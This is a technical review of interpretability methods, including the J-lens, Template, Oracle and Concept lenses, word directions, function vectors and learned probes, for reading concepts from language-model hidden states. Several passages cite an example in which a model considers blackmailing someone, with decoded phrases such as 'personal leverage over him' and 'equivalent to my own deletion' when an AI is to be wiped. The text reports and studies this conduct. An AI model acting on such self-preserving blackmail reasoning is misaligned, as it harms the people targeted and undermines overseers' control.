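Fixed associations are harder to rule out. In the prompt that Saurez and colleagues use for "apple", the name "Newton" alone may raise the reading for "apple", because the two words occur together so often. Running the probe on just "Newton" would show how much the rest of the sentence adds. Another check is to average the input embeddings of the prompt's words and compare the result with each candidate. If the right answer is already the closest match, the item is not evidence that the model's layers inferred anything.

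Facts made up for the test avoid this problem. The prompt "Dana keeps a spider and Lee keeps an ant. The number of legs on Lee's pet is" mentions both animals, so an echo should raise both words, and no association from the training text links Lee to ants. Swapping the two names changes which animal is relevant but keeps the same words. If the higher reading moves from "ant" to "spider" after the swap, neither spelling nor frequency can explain the change.

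## Concepts with several names or no single-token name

The word directions described so far belong to single tokens, but many concepts have no token of their own. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, takes at least two tokens. A lens can show "prompt" and "injection" only as separate entries, and a text about a vaccination reminder could produce the same two words. Other concepts have several single-token names, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles", and each gets only part of the score.

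### What a lens shows when the word is too long

The J-lens often shows only the first piece of a long word. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model considers blackmailing someone, and the top entries are "black" and "ext", the second presumably from "extortion". For photosynthesis, the best entry is "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail might take "black" for a colour.

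Most words are split into several tokens. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that less than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups words from many languages by meaning, are single tokens. The share should be much higher for common English words, because the database also contains rare words and whole expressions.

We can represent a multi-token name by the average of its tokens' vectors, but the average ignores their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. Two real words can also share a vector. For example, Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad".

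The J-lens recipe doesn't directly work for multi-token names either. It differentiates the score of one token, but a model produces "black hole" in two steps, and the score of "hole" depends on "black" coming first. Differentiating the probability of the whole phrase would require generating its first token in every context.

### Keeping the tokens in order

Valois and colleagues keep the order by not merging the vectors at all. They represent a word as a matrix, called a frame, whose columns are the unembedding vectors of its tokens. To compare a word $A$ of $k_1$ tokens with a word $B$ of $k_2$ tokens, they match first token with first token, second with second, and so on:

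$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_1,k_2)} a_j^{\top} M\, b_j .$$

Here $M$ is the inverse covariance matrix from Park's causal inner product. Suppose the vectors for "black", "hole" and "coffee" have length 1 and are orthogonal under this product. "Black hole" then scores 1 with itself, 0 with "hole black" and 0.5 with "black coffee".

However, the formula matches words by position, so the single word "black" scores $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with "black hole", while "hole" is compared with "black" and scores 0. The last word of an English compound usually carries the main meaning, so this ranking is often the wrong way round.

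For each concept, Valois and colleagues average the frames of its synonyms in WordNet and make the columns of the result orthogonal. This gave them over 100,000 concepts without running the model on any text. To read a concept of $k$ columns, they compare it with the hidden states at the last $k$ positions. This suits a word the model is currently writing, because each position then predicts one of the word's tokens. But when a prompt only implies a black hole, there is no reason for two neighbouring positions to represent "black" and "hole" in turn.

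The evidence for frames is also fairly weak. Valois and colleagues found that over 99% of words have linearly independent token vectors, but a few random vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost always be independent too. They also found that words line up with their own concept's frame while random frames do not, which is to be expected because the concept's frame is an average that includes those words.

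### Template Lens

The Template Lens, from an appendix to the J-lens paper, gives each word or phrase a single vector. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. Every passage stops just before the word would naturally appear and never uses it earlier. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position, which gives a mean $\mu_w$ for each word $w$. The word's direction at that layer is

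$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu) ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

Gurnee and colleagues relate this formula to the J-lens with the same kind of identity that Yan and colleagues use. By this identity, the average gradient of a function equals the slope of its best-fitting line if the hidden states are normally distributed. Here the function is the probability that $w$ comes next. Its average gradient is roughly what the J-lens computes for a single token, and the slope is $t_w$ times the overall probability of $w$ (ignoring $\lambda$). Real hidden states aren't normally distributed, so the match is approximate.

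On the blackmail example, the Template Lens gives "blackmail" itself. In a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the two lenses on 126 multi-step prompts whose hidden concepts had one to four tokens, and on 112 swaps. The J-lens got much worse at both tasks as concepts got longer, while the Template Lens performed about the same at all lengths. For single-token concepts, the Template Lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swaps. The pattern was reversed on the original set of 50 multi-step prompts, so neither lens has a clear advantage for concepts that both can represent.

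Like the tuned lens, the Template Lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step. It is also less reliable at the last layer, where its top ten entries included the model's next word only 67% of the time. A few words rank high on many unrelated texts, and Gurnee and colleagues remove them from the list. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and a concept missing from the list can't appear in a reading.

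### Oracle Lens

Listing every phrase in advance is impossible, so Gurnee and colleagues also trained two models to help read the hidden states of Claude Haiku 4.5. The reconstructor learns to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. The oracle receives a hidden state and proposes phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards it when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, comes close to the hidden state.

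The readings can be much more specific than single words. In the blackmail example, the phrases at an email's sign-off included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions the phrases resemble the text that comes next, but at full stops and line breaks they are often comments on the situation. For example, "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" appeared at the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped. When Gurnee and colleagues let the model continue from there, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

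A trained oracle could also invent plausible phrases. Gurnee and colleagues guard against this by freezing the reconstructor before they train the oracle, so the two models can't develop a private code. In sets of ten, the phrases explain 31% of the variance of the whitened hidden states, but a set can fit well even if some of its phrases are wrong. The examples are also selected, and two show the best of five attempts.

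### Concept Lens

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang looked for a method that needs less compute. Their Concept Lens takes the first tokens of words from an ordinary lens and has the model complete the words.

1. Take tokens from the J-lens ranking of a hidden state, such as "black". Give the model the original prompt together with each token, and let it complete the token to a concept, such as "black hole".
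2. Put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." Record the hidden states over that last sentence, subtract their usual values, and take a weighted average. This is the candidate's vector.
3. Convert the vector to the layer of the original hidden state, so that its J-lens effect stays as close as possible to what it was.
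4. Rank the candidates together with all single tokens by how well their directions agree with the hidden state.

The second step uses the echoes described earlier. The sentence about Paris never changes, so what remains after the subtraction comes mostly from the concept the model has just read. The result also reflects word order, because the model reads the phrase as a sequence.

To check these vectors, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens and fed them to the model in two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". The closest J-lens direction among the 500 words belonged to the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the directions of the two pieces gave the right word in only 23% to 67% of cases.

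The main test ran 2,400 prompts on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt implied a multi-token concept without naming it. A reading counted as correct if the concept ranked in the top ten in at least one layer in the middle range. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten when the concept is added to the candidates |
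|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The Template Lens did worst mainly because its list contained only a quarter of the answers, even after Gong and colleagues had extended it to 38,400 concepts. Dividing the second column by the first gives about 84% for both the Template Lens and the J-lens version of the Concept Lens. The two methods therefore rank a concept about equally well once it is a candidate, although the concepts on the fixed list may be easier. When every concept was a candidate, the Concept Lens did better.

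Because the model sees the original prompt in the first step, it may infer "black hole" from the text rather than from the hidden state. A candidate is therefore evidence about the hidden state only if it scores highly. Gong and colleagues tested the scoring by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting a hidden state from a prompt about another concept. The ranking shifted towards that concept.

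The readings also depend heavily on a prompt's wording. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three ways, keeping the description of the concept and the question the same. The share of concepts in the top ten ranged from 31% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 56% for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-14B, it ranged from 0.3% to 4.2%, compared with 31.5% on the full original set. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts.

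Swaps with the J-lens version moved the new answer into the top ten and the old one out of it in 16% to 59% of trials. This is a weaker criterion than changing the top answer. Swaps with the Template Lens met it in only 1% to 10% of trials, which is surprising given how well they worked on Claude. The rebuilt Template Lens may differ from the original in some important detail, or the method may work better on Claude than on open models.

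The methods differ most in the computing time and money they need. Gong and colleagues report that preparing the Concept Lens for 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B takes 0.1 hours on an A100 processor if a J-lens already exists, and each reading of all layers takes about four seconds. They report that the Template Lens needs 20 to 30 A100-hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing the passages, and that the Oracle Lens needs an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours for one layer.

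### Several names for one concept

Suppose a model assigns next-word probabilities of 0.3 to "bicycle", 0.3 to "bike" and 0.4 to "car". "Car" ranks first, although the two words for a bicycle have a combined probability of 0.6. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions. A model may favour "bathtub" when asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, but if the only correct option is "whirlpool bath", the probability assigned to "bathtub" doesn't count towards it.

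When a concept has several names, they compete for probability in a text answer, because probabilities add up to 1. Having several names also makes a ranked reading worse, because each name is ranked by its own score and the names take up several places in the list. But the inner product of a hidden state with the vector for "bicycle" depends only on those two vectors. If "bicycle" and "bike" each had probability 0.3, deleting "bike" from the vocabulary would raise the probability of "bicycle" to 0.43 but not change the inner product.

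One can therefore compare the inner product for "bicycle" across prompts without considering "bike". Comparing it with the inner product for "car" is less safe, because the scores learned in training already reflect the split in probability between "bicycle" and "bike". Suppose the next token names a bicycle with probability 0.6 and a car with probability 0.4. If the bicycle had a single name, its logit would be $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ above that of "car". With two equally likely names, each name's logit is $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$ below that of "car".

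Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". This keeps a rare name like "whirlpool bath" from scoring low merely because it is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions.

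It is less clear that competition between names caused the original errors. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about causes and effects, such as why a bar closed. They compared how probable each of two possible reasons made the same sentence, "the bar closed", so no names competed. But accuracy with plain probabilities rose for only four of eight model sizes, and for the largest model it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. They think the reversed questions were less natural. Alternatively, the correction may help mainly by removing a preference for common answers, much as subtracting a word's average score does.

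Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition can't change the answer if the probability left for all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45. In the bicycle example, 0.3 remains and the gap is 0.1, so competition can change the answer.

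Listing the options in the prompt and adding a worked example removed the problem in most cases, but this did not always improve accuracy, which dropped substantially for some models. This check would be useful for the text answers that Saurez and colleagues compared with their probe, since a class with several common names may score lower than the others for this reason alone.

When a concept has several names, the direct solution is to add up their probabilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with J-lens readings for a chosen group of words, to test whether the total can predict a model's behaviour. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that one rarely knows every synonym.

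### A set of directions for one concept

The content of a hidden state can also be spread across several names. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. When the input is a photograph of a bicycle, it contains no token for the word "bicycle", so they expected the concept to be spread over more words than in a text-only model. They built a set of J-lens directions for each concept in two ways.

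A word-form set starts with the concept's name and adds other spellings, then inflections, synonyms and translations, and finally the first tokens of forms that take several tokens. For the Canadian flag, six of the top eight entries were such forms, including "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese name 加拿大. No other concept in that hidden state ranked above fifth.

Huang and Wang build a greedy set of words from the hidden state itself. They subtract the average hidden state for other concepts under the same question, then use a search much like gradient pursuit to break the difference down into a non-negative sum of a few J-lens directions. The words for those directions form the set. For the Canadian flag, the words with the largest weights were "Canada" (42.1), "Canadian" (40.7) and "maple" (22.6), although "maple" ranked only 116th in the ordinary reading.

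Word-form sets and greedy sets both accounted for more of the hidden state than the name alone, and greedy sets of 15 to 35 words accounted for substantially more than word-form sets. The full word-form sets, however, covered more of the top ten entries. The greedy sets did well partly because the procedure chooses their words to fit the same hidden state on which they are scored. It would be fairer to choose the words using some pictures of bicycles and measure the fit on others.

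The sets also differed in swaps, which replace the part of the hidden state along a concept's directions. When the question was which country a flag represents, swapping along the name's direction changed nearly every answer. When the question was about the country's capital, greedy sets of five directions changed nearly every answer, while the largest word-form sets, with about eight directions per concept, changed fewer than half.

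Some of this success may come from copying the answer. Huang and Wang take the replacement from a run with the other flag and the same question, and they edit every layer of the language part. In the late layers of that run, the hidden state already holds the other capital. They exclude the names of the capitals from the greedy sets, but the remaining directions may still overlap with the directions for those names. The result would be more convincing if the replacement came from a run with a different question, such as one about the country's language.

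### Is a chosen set still zero-shot?

Using a set of word forms is as zero-shot as using a single word, because listing the names takes a dictionary but no labelled images or prompts. The list should be complete before anyone looks at the results, since adding and removing names until the readings improve would amount to using labels. It should also leave out first tokens such as "can" for "Canada", which have other common uses.

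A greedy set is not zero-shot, even though all its directions come from the vocabulary. Choosing the words requires at least one input known to show the concept and others known to show different concepts. Choosing 5 words from about 150,000 can also convey up to 79 bits of information, compared with at most 10 bits for choosing one of 1,024 attention heads.

The Template Lens isn't zero-shot either, because each passage is in effect an implicit prompt labelled with the word it leads up to. The labels are easy to produce, since a language model writes the passages, but the method still needs them. The Oracle Lens also depends on these labels through its reconstructor. The Concept Lens is zero-shot, because it derives the vector for "prompt injection" from the phrase alone and fits its weights on 300 unrelated single-token words. The other methods should be compared with an ordinary probe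 trained on the same passages or images.

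## Information that the model uses and word directions miss

A reading can miss a concept that has a good single-token name, because the model may hold the information in a form that no word direction picks up. This is clearest in tasks where the model's behaviour shows that it has the information. For example, a model that breaks lines of text at the right width must keep track of their length, even if a lens shows no number.

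### Counting characters without a number

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven short passages, each several lines long, and three tasks: continue the passage, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number's name. They counted the prompt positions where a two-digit number or a number word ranked among the top three in the J-lens. They also swapped every number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties. The results for one passage were as follows.

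| Task | Positions showing a number | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | breaks the line at about the right width | no change |
| Give the number of characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the number's first letter | more than 20 | F | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. Numbers were most readable in the first-letter task, where the model never had to write a number, so the readings there are not just preparation for writing one.

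The model broke the lines correctly while no number was readable, which is better evidence for this than the failed swap in the continuation task. A swap hardly changes a hidden state that contains neither number, so its failure adds little. The model might, for example, represent length along directions that vary smoothly from short to long and don't match any particular number word. This would also help explain why none of the 48 swaps of number words worked in the earlier experiment with sixteen question templates.

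### Grammar without its labels

Gurnee and colleagues found similar cases in grammar. They showed the model the same passage after asking it either for the next word or for a property of the text, such as its tense. Because the passage was identical, any difference between the readings at its tokens must come from the question.

One passage stopped just before an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model output "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens. When asked for the part of speech, it output "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions in the passage. With another passage, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more passages tested British spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. The property's name appeared at few or no positions when the model only had to continue the text, and at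 several when it had to name the property. The predicted word always fitted the property. For example, it was "colour" after the passage with British spelling.

The J-lens direction for "adjective" captures what makes the model output the word "adjective". To predict an adjective, the model instead has to raise the scores of words like "unacceptable" and "unusual", so it makes sense that the direction can miss information the model uses for that prediction.

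These are only six examples, and the questions differ in wording as well as in task. A question about parts of speech could raise "noun" and "verb" along with "adjective", just as a list of animals raised the names of animals the model had not yet read. Counting the wrong labels at the same positions would show the size of this effect. The count wouldn't change the finding that the model chose a suitable adjective while no word for that category was readable.

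### A readable word that the task doesn't need

The opposite can also happen. Gurnee and colleagues wrote eight passages whose language is obvious but never named, and asked several kinds of question about each. They then swapped the word direction for that language with another language's in the hidden states at the question's tokens. The answers below are for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

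| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

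The language's name was about equally readable in all these conditions. Across the eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or inferred something from it, but it had little effect on continuing the text or detecting the change of language. The same swap replaced authors and currencies, so the small effect can't be explained by the swap being too weak.

But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still attend to the passage, whose hidden states contained the Spanish words and perhaps an unchanged "Spanish" component. The experiment therefore shows only that continuing the text doesn't depend on the language's name at the question tokens. Showing that it doesn't depend on the name anywhere would also require swapping it throughout the passage.

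### Removing the strongest word directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the model on a wider variety of tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens directions from the hidden state at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the removal would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of words.

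In the strongest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding answers in a given text. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps partly made up for the missing directions.

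The unaffected tasks may still use word directions. For a sentiment question, "positive" and "negative" are likely outputs, so the procedure would leave their directions in place, even though these words matter most just before the answer. It also keeps every direction outside the top ten. The results do show that many tasks depend much less on the strongest of these directions than two-hop reasoning does.

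### How much of a concept lies outside

To measure what word directions miss, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, built from 16 J-lens directions, accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of each concept vector's variance.

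The share is also small for complete hidden states. With about 25 J-lens directions, the typical number active at once, the J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

One experiment compared how the two parts of the concept vector affect what the model reports. The model was asked to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was going to say "soccer", a swap was meant to make it say "rugby". The test covered fourteen categories, and the replacement was never among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap.

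| Direction used for the swap | Replacement reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens direction of the word | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |
| Remainder, with the relevant word coordinates held fixed | 0% |

This test favours the J-lens because its directions are defined as those that make the model say particular words. The test is good evidence that the remainder contributes little to naming a concept, but the model may use the remainder for other things. On the two-hop questions, for instance, swapping along the remainder changed 28% of the answers.

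The comparison also gives both parts the same length, although the remainder is much longer in the original concept vector. Variance here means squared length, so a component with 6.5% of the variance has about $\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$ of the vector's length, and the remainder has about 0.97. The remainder might therefore have a larger effect at its original length than it had in the swap.

A second experiment makes this unlikely, at least for reports. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, added either the J-space component of a concept vector or the remainder to the hidden states of the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The J-space component led the model to name the concept almost as often as the J-lens direction did. The remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

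### How a small component can have a large effect

How much a component matters depends on its length and on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose a hidden state has a J-space component of length 0.25 and a remainder of length 0.97, and a later layer responds to them with weights 10 and 1. The total response is then

$$10 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.97 = 3.47 .$$

The J-space component supplies 2.5 of this, or 72%, although it has only about 6% of the variance.

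Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the feed-forward block of the next layer and compared the size of its output with the usual size for random directions. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens directions was up to about ten times as large. For the directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to, it was about the same as for random directions. This measurement is approximate, because the block normally receives a complete hidden state and may respond differently to a direction on its own. A large output is also not necessarily useful.

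Attention can add to the effect by copying word directions to later positions. The researchers picked out the 1% of middle-layer heads that passed on J-lens directions most strongly and with the least mixing. When they switched these heads off, the model reported an implanted concept in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The selected heads therefore matter much more for reporting a concept from earlier in the text than for most next-word predictions.

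### Vectors that set a task

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the capital of a country. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed such vectors from the hidden states at the last token of a prompt:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{with worked examples}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{without examples}) .$$

Adding $v_{\text{task}}$ to a prompt without examples can then replace the examples. Nadaf tested all 72 combinations of twelve tasks and six models. The tasks included antonyms, past tenses and translation into Spanish, and the models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

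Nadaf expected to find cases where the logit lens could decode the answer but steering with the function vector could not produce it. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. Decoding counted as successful if, at the lens's best layer, the right token ranked in the top ten for more than 10% of the unsteered prompts.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
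| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The result was mostly the reverse of what Nadaf expected. For capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens found only 5.6% of the answers. (Another table lists steering accuracy as 66.5%, which is still far higher.) For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, steering reached 96% and the lens found 4.7%.

However, the two measures score answers differently. On most tasks, steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens succeeds only if it shows the answer's first token immediately. The lens's 5.6% for capitals comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. The low score there therefore means that the unsteered model itself rarely ranked the scored token in its top ten, not that the lens missed a prediction.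 The model might have started its answer with "the city of", or used a version of the token with a leading space that the scoring didn't count.

The same doubt applies to the readings after steering. In the base version of Llama, the lens still found at most 7.8% of the capitals, although the steered model usually got them right. If the last layer was included, only a difference in scoring could explain this gap. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's score on the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that function vectors work by different mechanisms in different model families, but differences in how the models begin their answers could also explain this pattern.

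Reading the function vectors directly avoids this scoring problem. Nadaf passed them through the output layer and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. The average share was between 0.3% and 3.5%, depending on the model, and the top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday" even for tasks with over 90% accuracy. There is no reason for a vector for finding capitals to favour Paris over Tokyo, but it might raise the scores of all capitals or of the word "capital", and the count would not include that word.

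The logit lens is also poorly suited to reading function vectors, since it often fails in early layers, where these vectors tend to work best. The J-lens, which appeared three months later, would be a better test. Gurnee and colleagues cite other work that did find function vectors interpretable as vocabulary words, so whether they can be read this way remains an open question.

Nadaf also tried two stronger ways of reading the answers. One, a simplified tuned lens that only rescales and shifts each coordinate, found the answer in 1 of 14 cases (the main comparison used four fewer cases). Rescaling can't correct for coordinates that later layers swap, as in the earlier example with France and Italy, so the answers could still lie along other linear directions.

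A small neural network trained on the hidden states recovered the answers in 5 of the 10 cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it ranked the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the same network trained on shuffled labels. These hidden states clearly contained information that the logit lens missed. Three of the five failures involved the colours of objects. They are poor evidence that the information was absent, because there are so few colours that the network scored 88% to 99% even when trained on shuffled labels, which left little room for a higher score with the real ones.

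### Detecting without naming

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), Oskin measured separately whether parts of a model detect something definite and whether their output corresponds to words. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter model in which each feed-forward unit combines two detectors, $A$ and $B$, with values between 0 and 1. Some units compute $AB$, which is high when both detectors are on, and others compute $A(1-B)$, which is high when $A$ is on and $B$ is off.

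A detector counted as selective if more than half of its values were within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its value varied enough between contexts. In the feed-forward layers, 78% of the detectors were selective. The logit lens linked only 38.7% of them to a nameable category of words. When a match from either the logit lens or a learned lens for each layer counted, the share rose to 65.3%, which left about 35% without a name.

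The learned lens also showed intermediate steps that the logit lens missed. Given the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the model answers "worst". The learned lens gave "opposite" for a feed-forward unit in layer 5 of 12, while the logit lens showed nothing relevant until layer 9. In this case, the logit lens missed information that did correspond to a word.

However, the percentages don't show how many of the detected features lack names. A unit's selectivity depends on what it responds to, but its name depends on what it adds to the residual stream. A unit that detects line breaks might raise the scores of capitalised words. The naming test also used only seven categories, so a unit could write clear words and still count as unnamed. Oskin warns that many detectors are close to the threshold for variation, so the selective share can change by tens of points during training.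 All the results come from one small model with an unusual design, trained once.

For example, one pattern in the late layers responds to the boundaries of clauses and sentences. It is spread over 21 units, and its output doesn't correspond to any word. Removing it slightly changed the model's predictions, so the model did use it. Features tied to particular tokens were easier to locate, and a single unit could detect line breaks perfectly.

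Results from the same model show that variance alone can be a poor guide to which information matters. In each layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the output of the units that compute $AB$. At layer 10, Oskin removed the whole output and put back only this pattern, which recovered 3.7% of the lost performance.

### Combining a reading with a swap

If the word is readable and the swap changes the answer to match, that is good evidence that the model uses the word's direction for that question, provided the direction doesn't overlap with the directions for the answers. For example, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer from the peseta to the franc.

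If the word is readable but the swap has no effect, the task probably doesn't depend on that direction at the positions and layers tested. This conclusion requires evidence that the same swap can change the answer to another question. Even then, the model may use the concept in another form, or use the same direction elsewhere in the text.

Sometimes swapping two word directions works even though the word can't be read from the hidden state. A swap only exchanges the amounts of the source and target directions already in the hidden state, so at least one of them must have been present, and the cut-off for a reading was probably too strict. By contrast, if adding a concept or function vector changes the answer, later layers can respond to that direction, but the model may not have been using it before.

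When the word isn't readable and the swap fails, the concept may still be present in another form. The model's behaviour can help show whether it is. For example, a model that breaks lines at the right width has some information about their length. Asking the model for the count can make a number appear in the reading, but the question also changes what the model computes, so this doesn't show that the number was there before.

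## Word directions compared with directions learned from examples

Someone who has labelled prompts about France can learn a direction from them instead of taking it from the word "France". Few experiments have compared the two kinds of direction on the same prompts, and the results don't clearly favour either. Learned directions also share several weaknesses of word directions. Both depend on how a prompt is worded and on the position where the hidden state is read.

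### Four ways to learn a direction

The simplest learned direction is the difference between two averages:

$$d_{\text{means}} = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent}) .$$

A logistic probe instead looks for the $v$ and $b$ that make the correct labels most probable under

$$p(\text{present} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}} .$$

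*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the probe uses every example, not only the averages, so it can separate the classes better when the difference between the averages separates them poorly. Suppose the two averages differ by $(2, 1)$, and the hidden states in each class have variance 16 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. For normally distributed classes, reading along $(2,1)$ gives an AUC of 0.67. The best direction is $\Sigma^{-1} d_{\text{means}} = (0.125, 4)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. It gives an AUC of 0.93 because it puts little weight on the noisy first coordinate. The Template Lens corrects for noise in the same way.

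A third method learns from facts. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, started from the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues. For the relation "is located in the country of", such a map takes the hidden state $s$ at "Paris" to the hidden state $o$ at "France" by $o \approx Ws + b$, where $W$ is an average Jacobian over example prompts. Chanin and colleagues run the map backwards:

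$$v_{\text{France}} \propto \operatorname{mean}\big(W^{\dagger}(o - b)\big) .$$

$W^{\dagger}$ is a pseudoinverse that keeps only the 192 strongest directions of $W$. The J-lens also carries a word's vector back through an average Jacobian, but it uses the transpose. For example, if $W$ multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, then for the target $(1,1)$ the transpose gives $(4,1)$ and the inverse gives $(0.25,1)$. A change in the direction $(4,1)$ raises the score fastest, while $(0.25,1)$ is the state that $W$ maps to the target.

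On Llama-2-7b, the inverted maps gave the right object for 81% of test subjects, compared with 73% for a linear classifier trained on the hidden states and 70% for plain averages. In edits meant to replace the object, the inverted maps made the new object more probable than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the classifier and 55% for the averages. These figures cover only facts that the model already answered correctly. Chanin and colleagues did not include a direction taken from the object's name alone in the comparison.

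Sparse autoencoders provide the fourth kind. Feature $j$ has a value such as $\max(0,\, e_j \cdot h + b_j)$, where the autoencoder learns $e_j$ and $b_j$ in training. Labels are used only to pick the feature that best matches the concept. According to an evaluation that Saurez and colleagues cite, such features do not consistently beat simple linear baselines at detecting concepts.

### How many labels it takes

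A direction learned from a few examples can be worse than an imperfect word direction. Suppose hidden states have 4,000 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the true class averages lie 3 units apart. With $n$ examples per class, the noise in the estimated difference between the averages has a squared length of about $2 \times 4000/n$. The expected quality of the estimated direction is then roughly as follows.

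| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In this example, a word direction with a cosine of 0.43 to the true one would do as well as a direction learned from 200 labelled examples per class. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so fewer examples may be enough to match the word direction, but its advantage is still greatest when labels are scarce.

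The choice of learning method matters less once there are several hundred labels. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a difference of means recovered about 97% of the performance of probes trained on 400 examples. Most of the gap came from a few concepts, including deception and causation. The paper calls the difference of means unsupervised, but it requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

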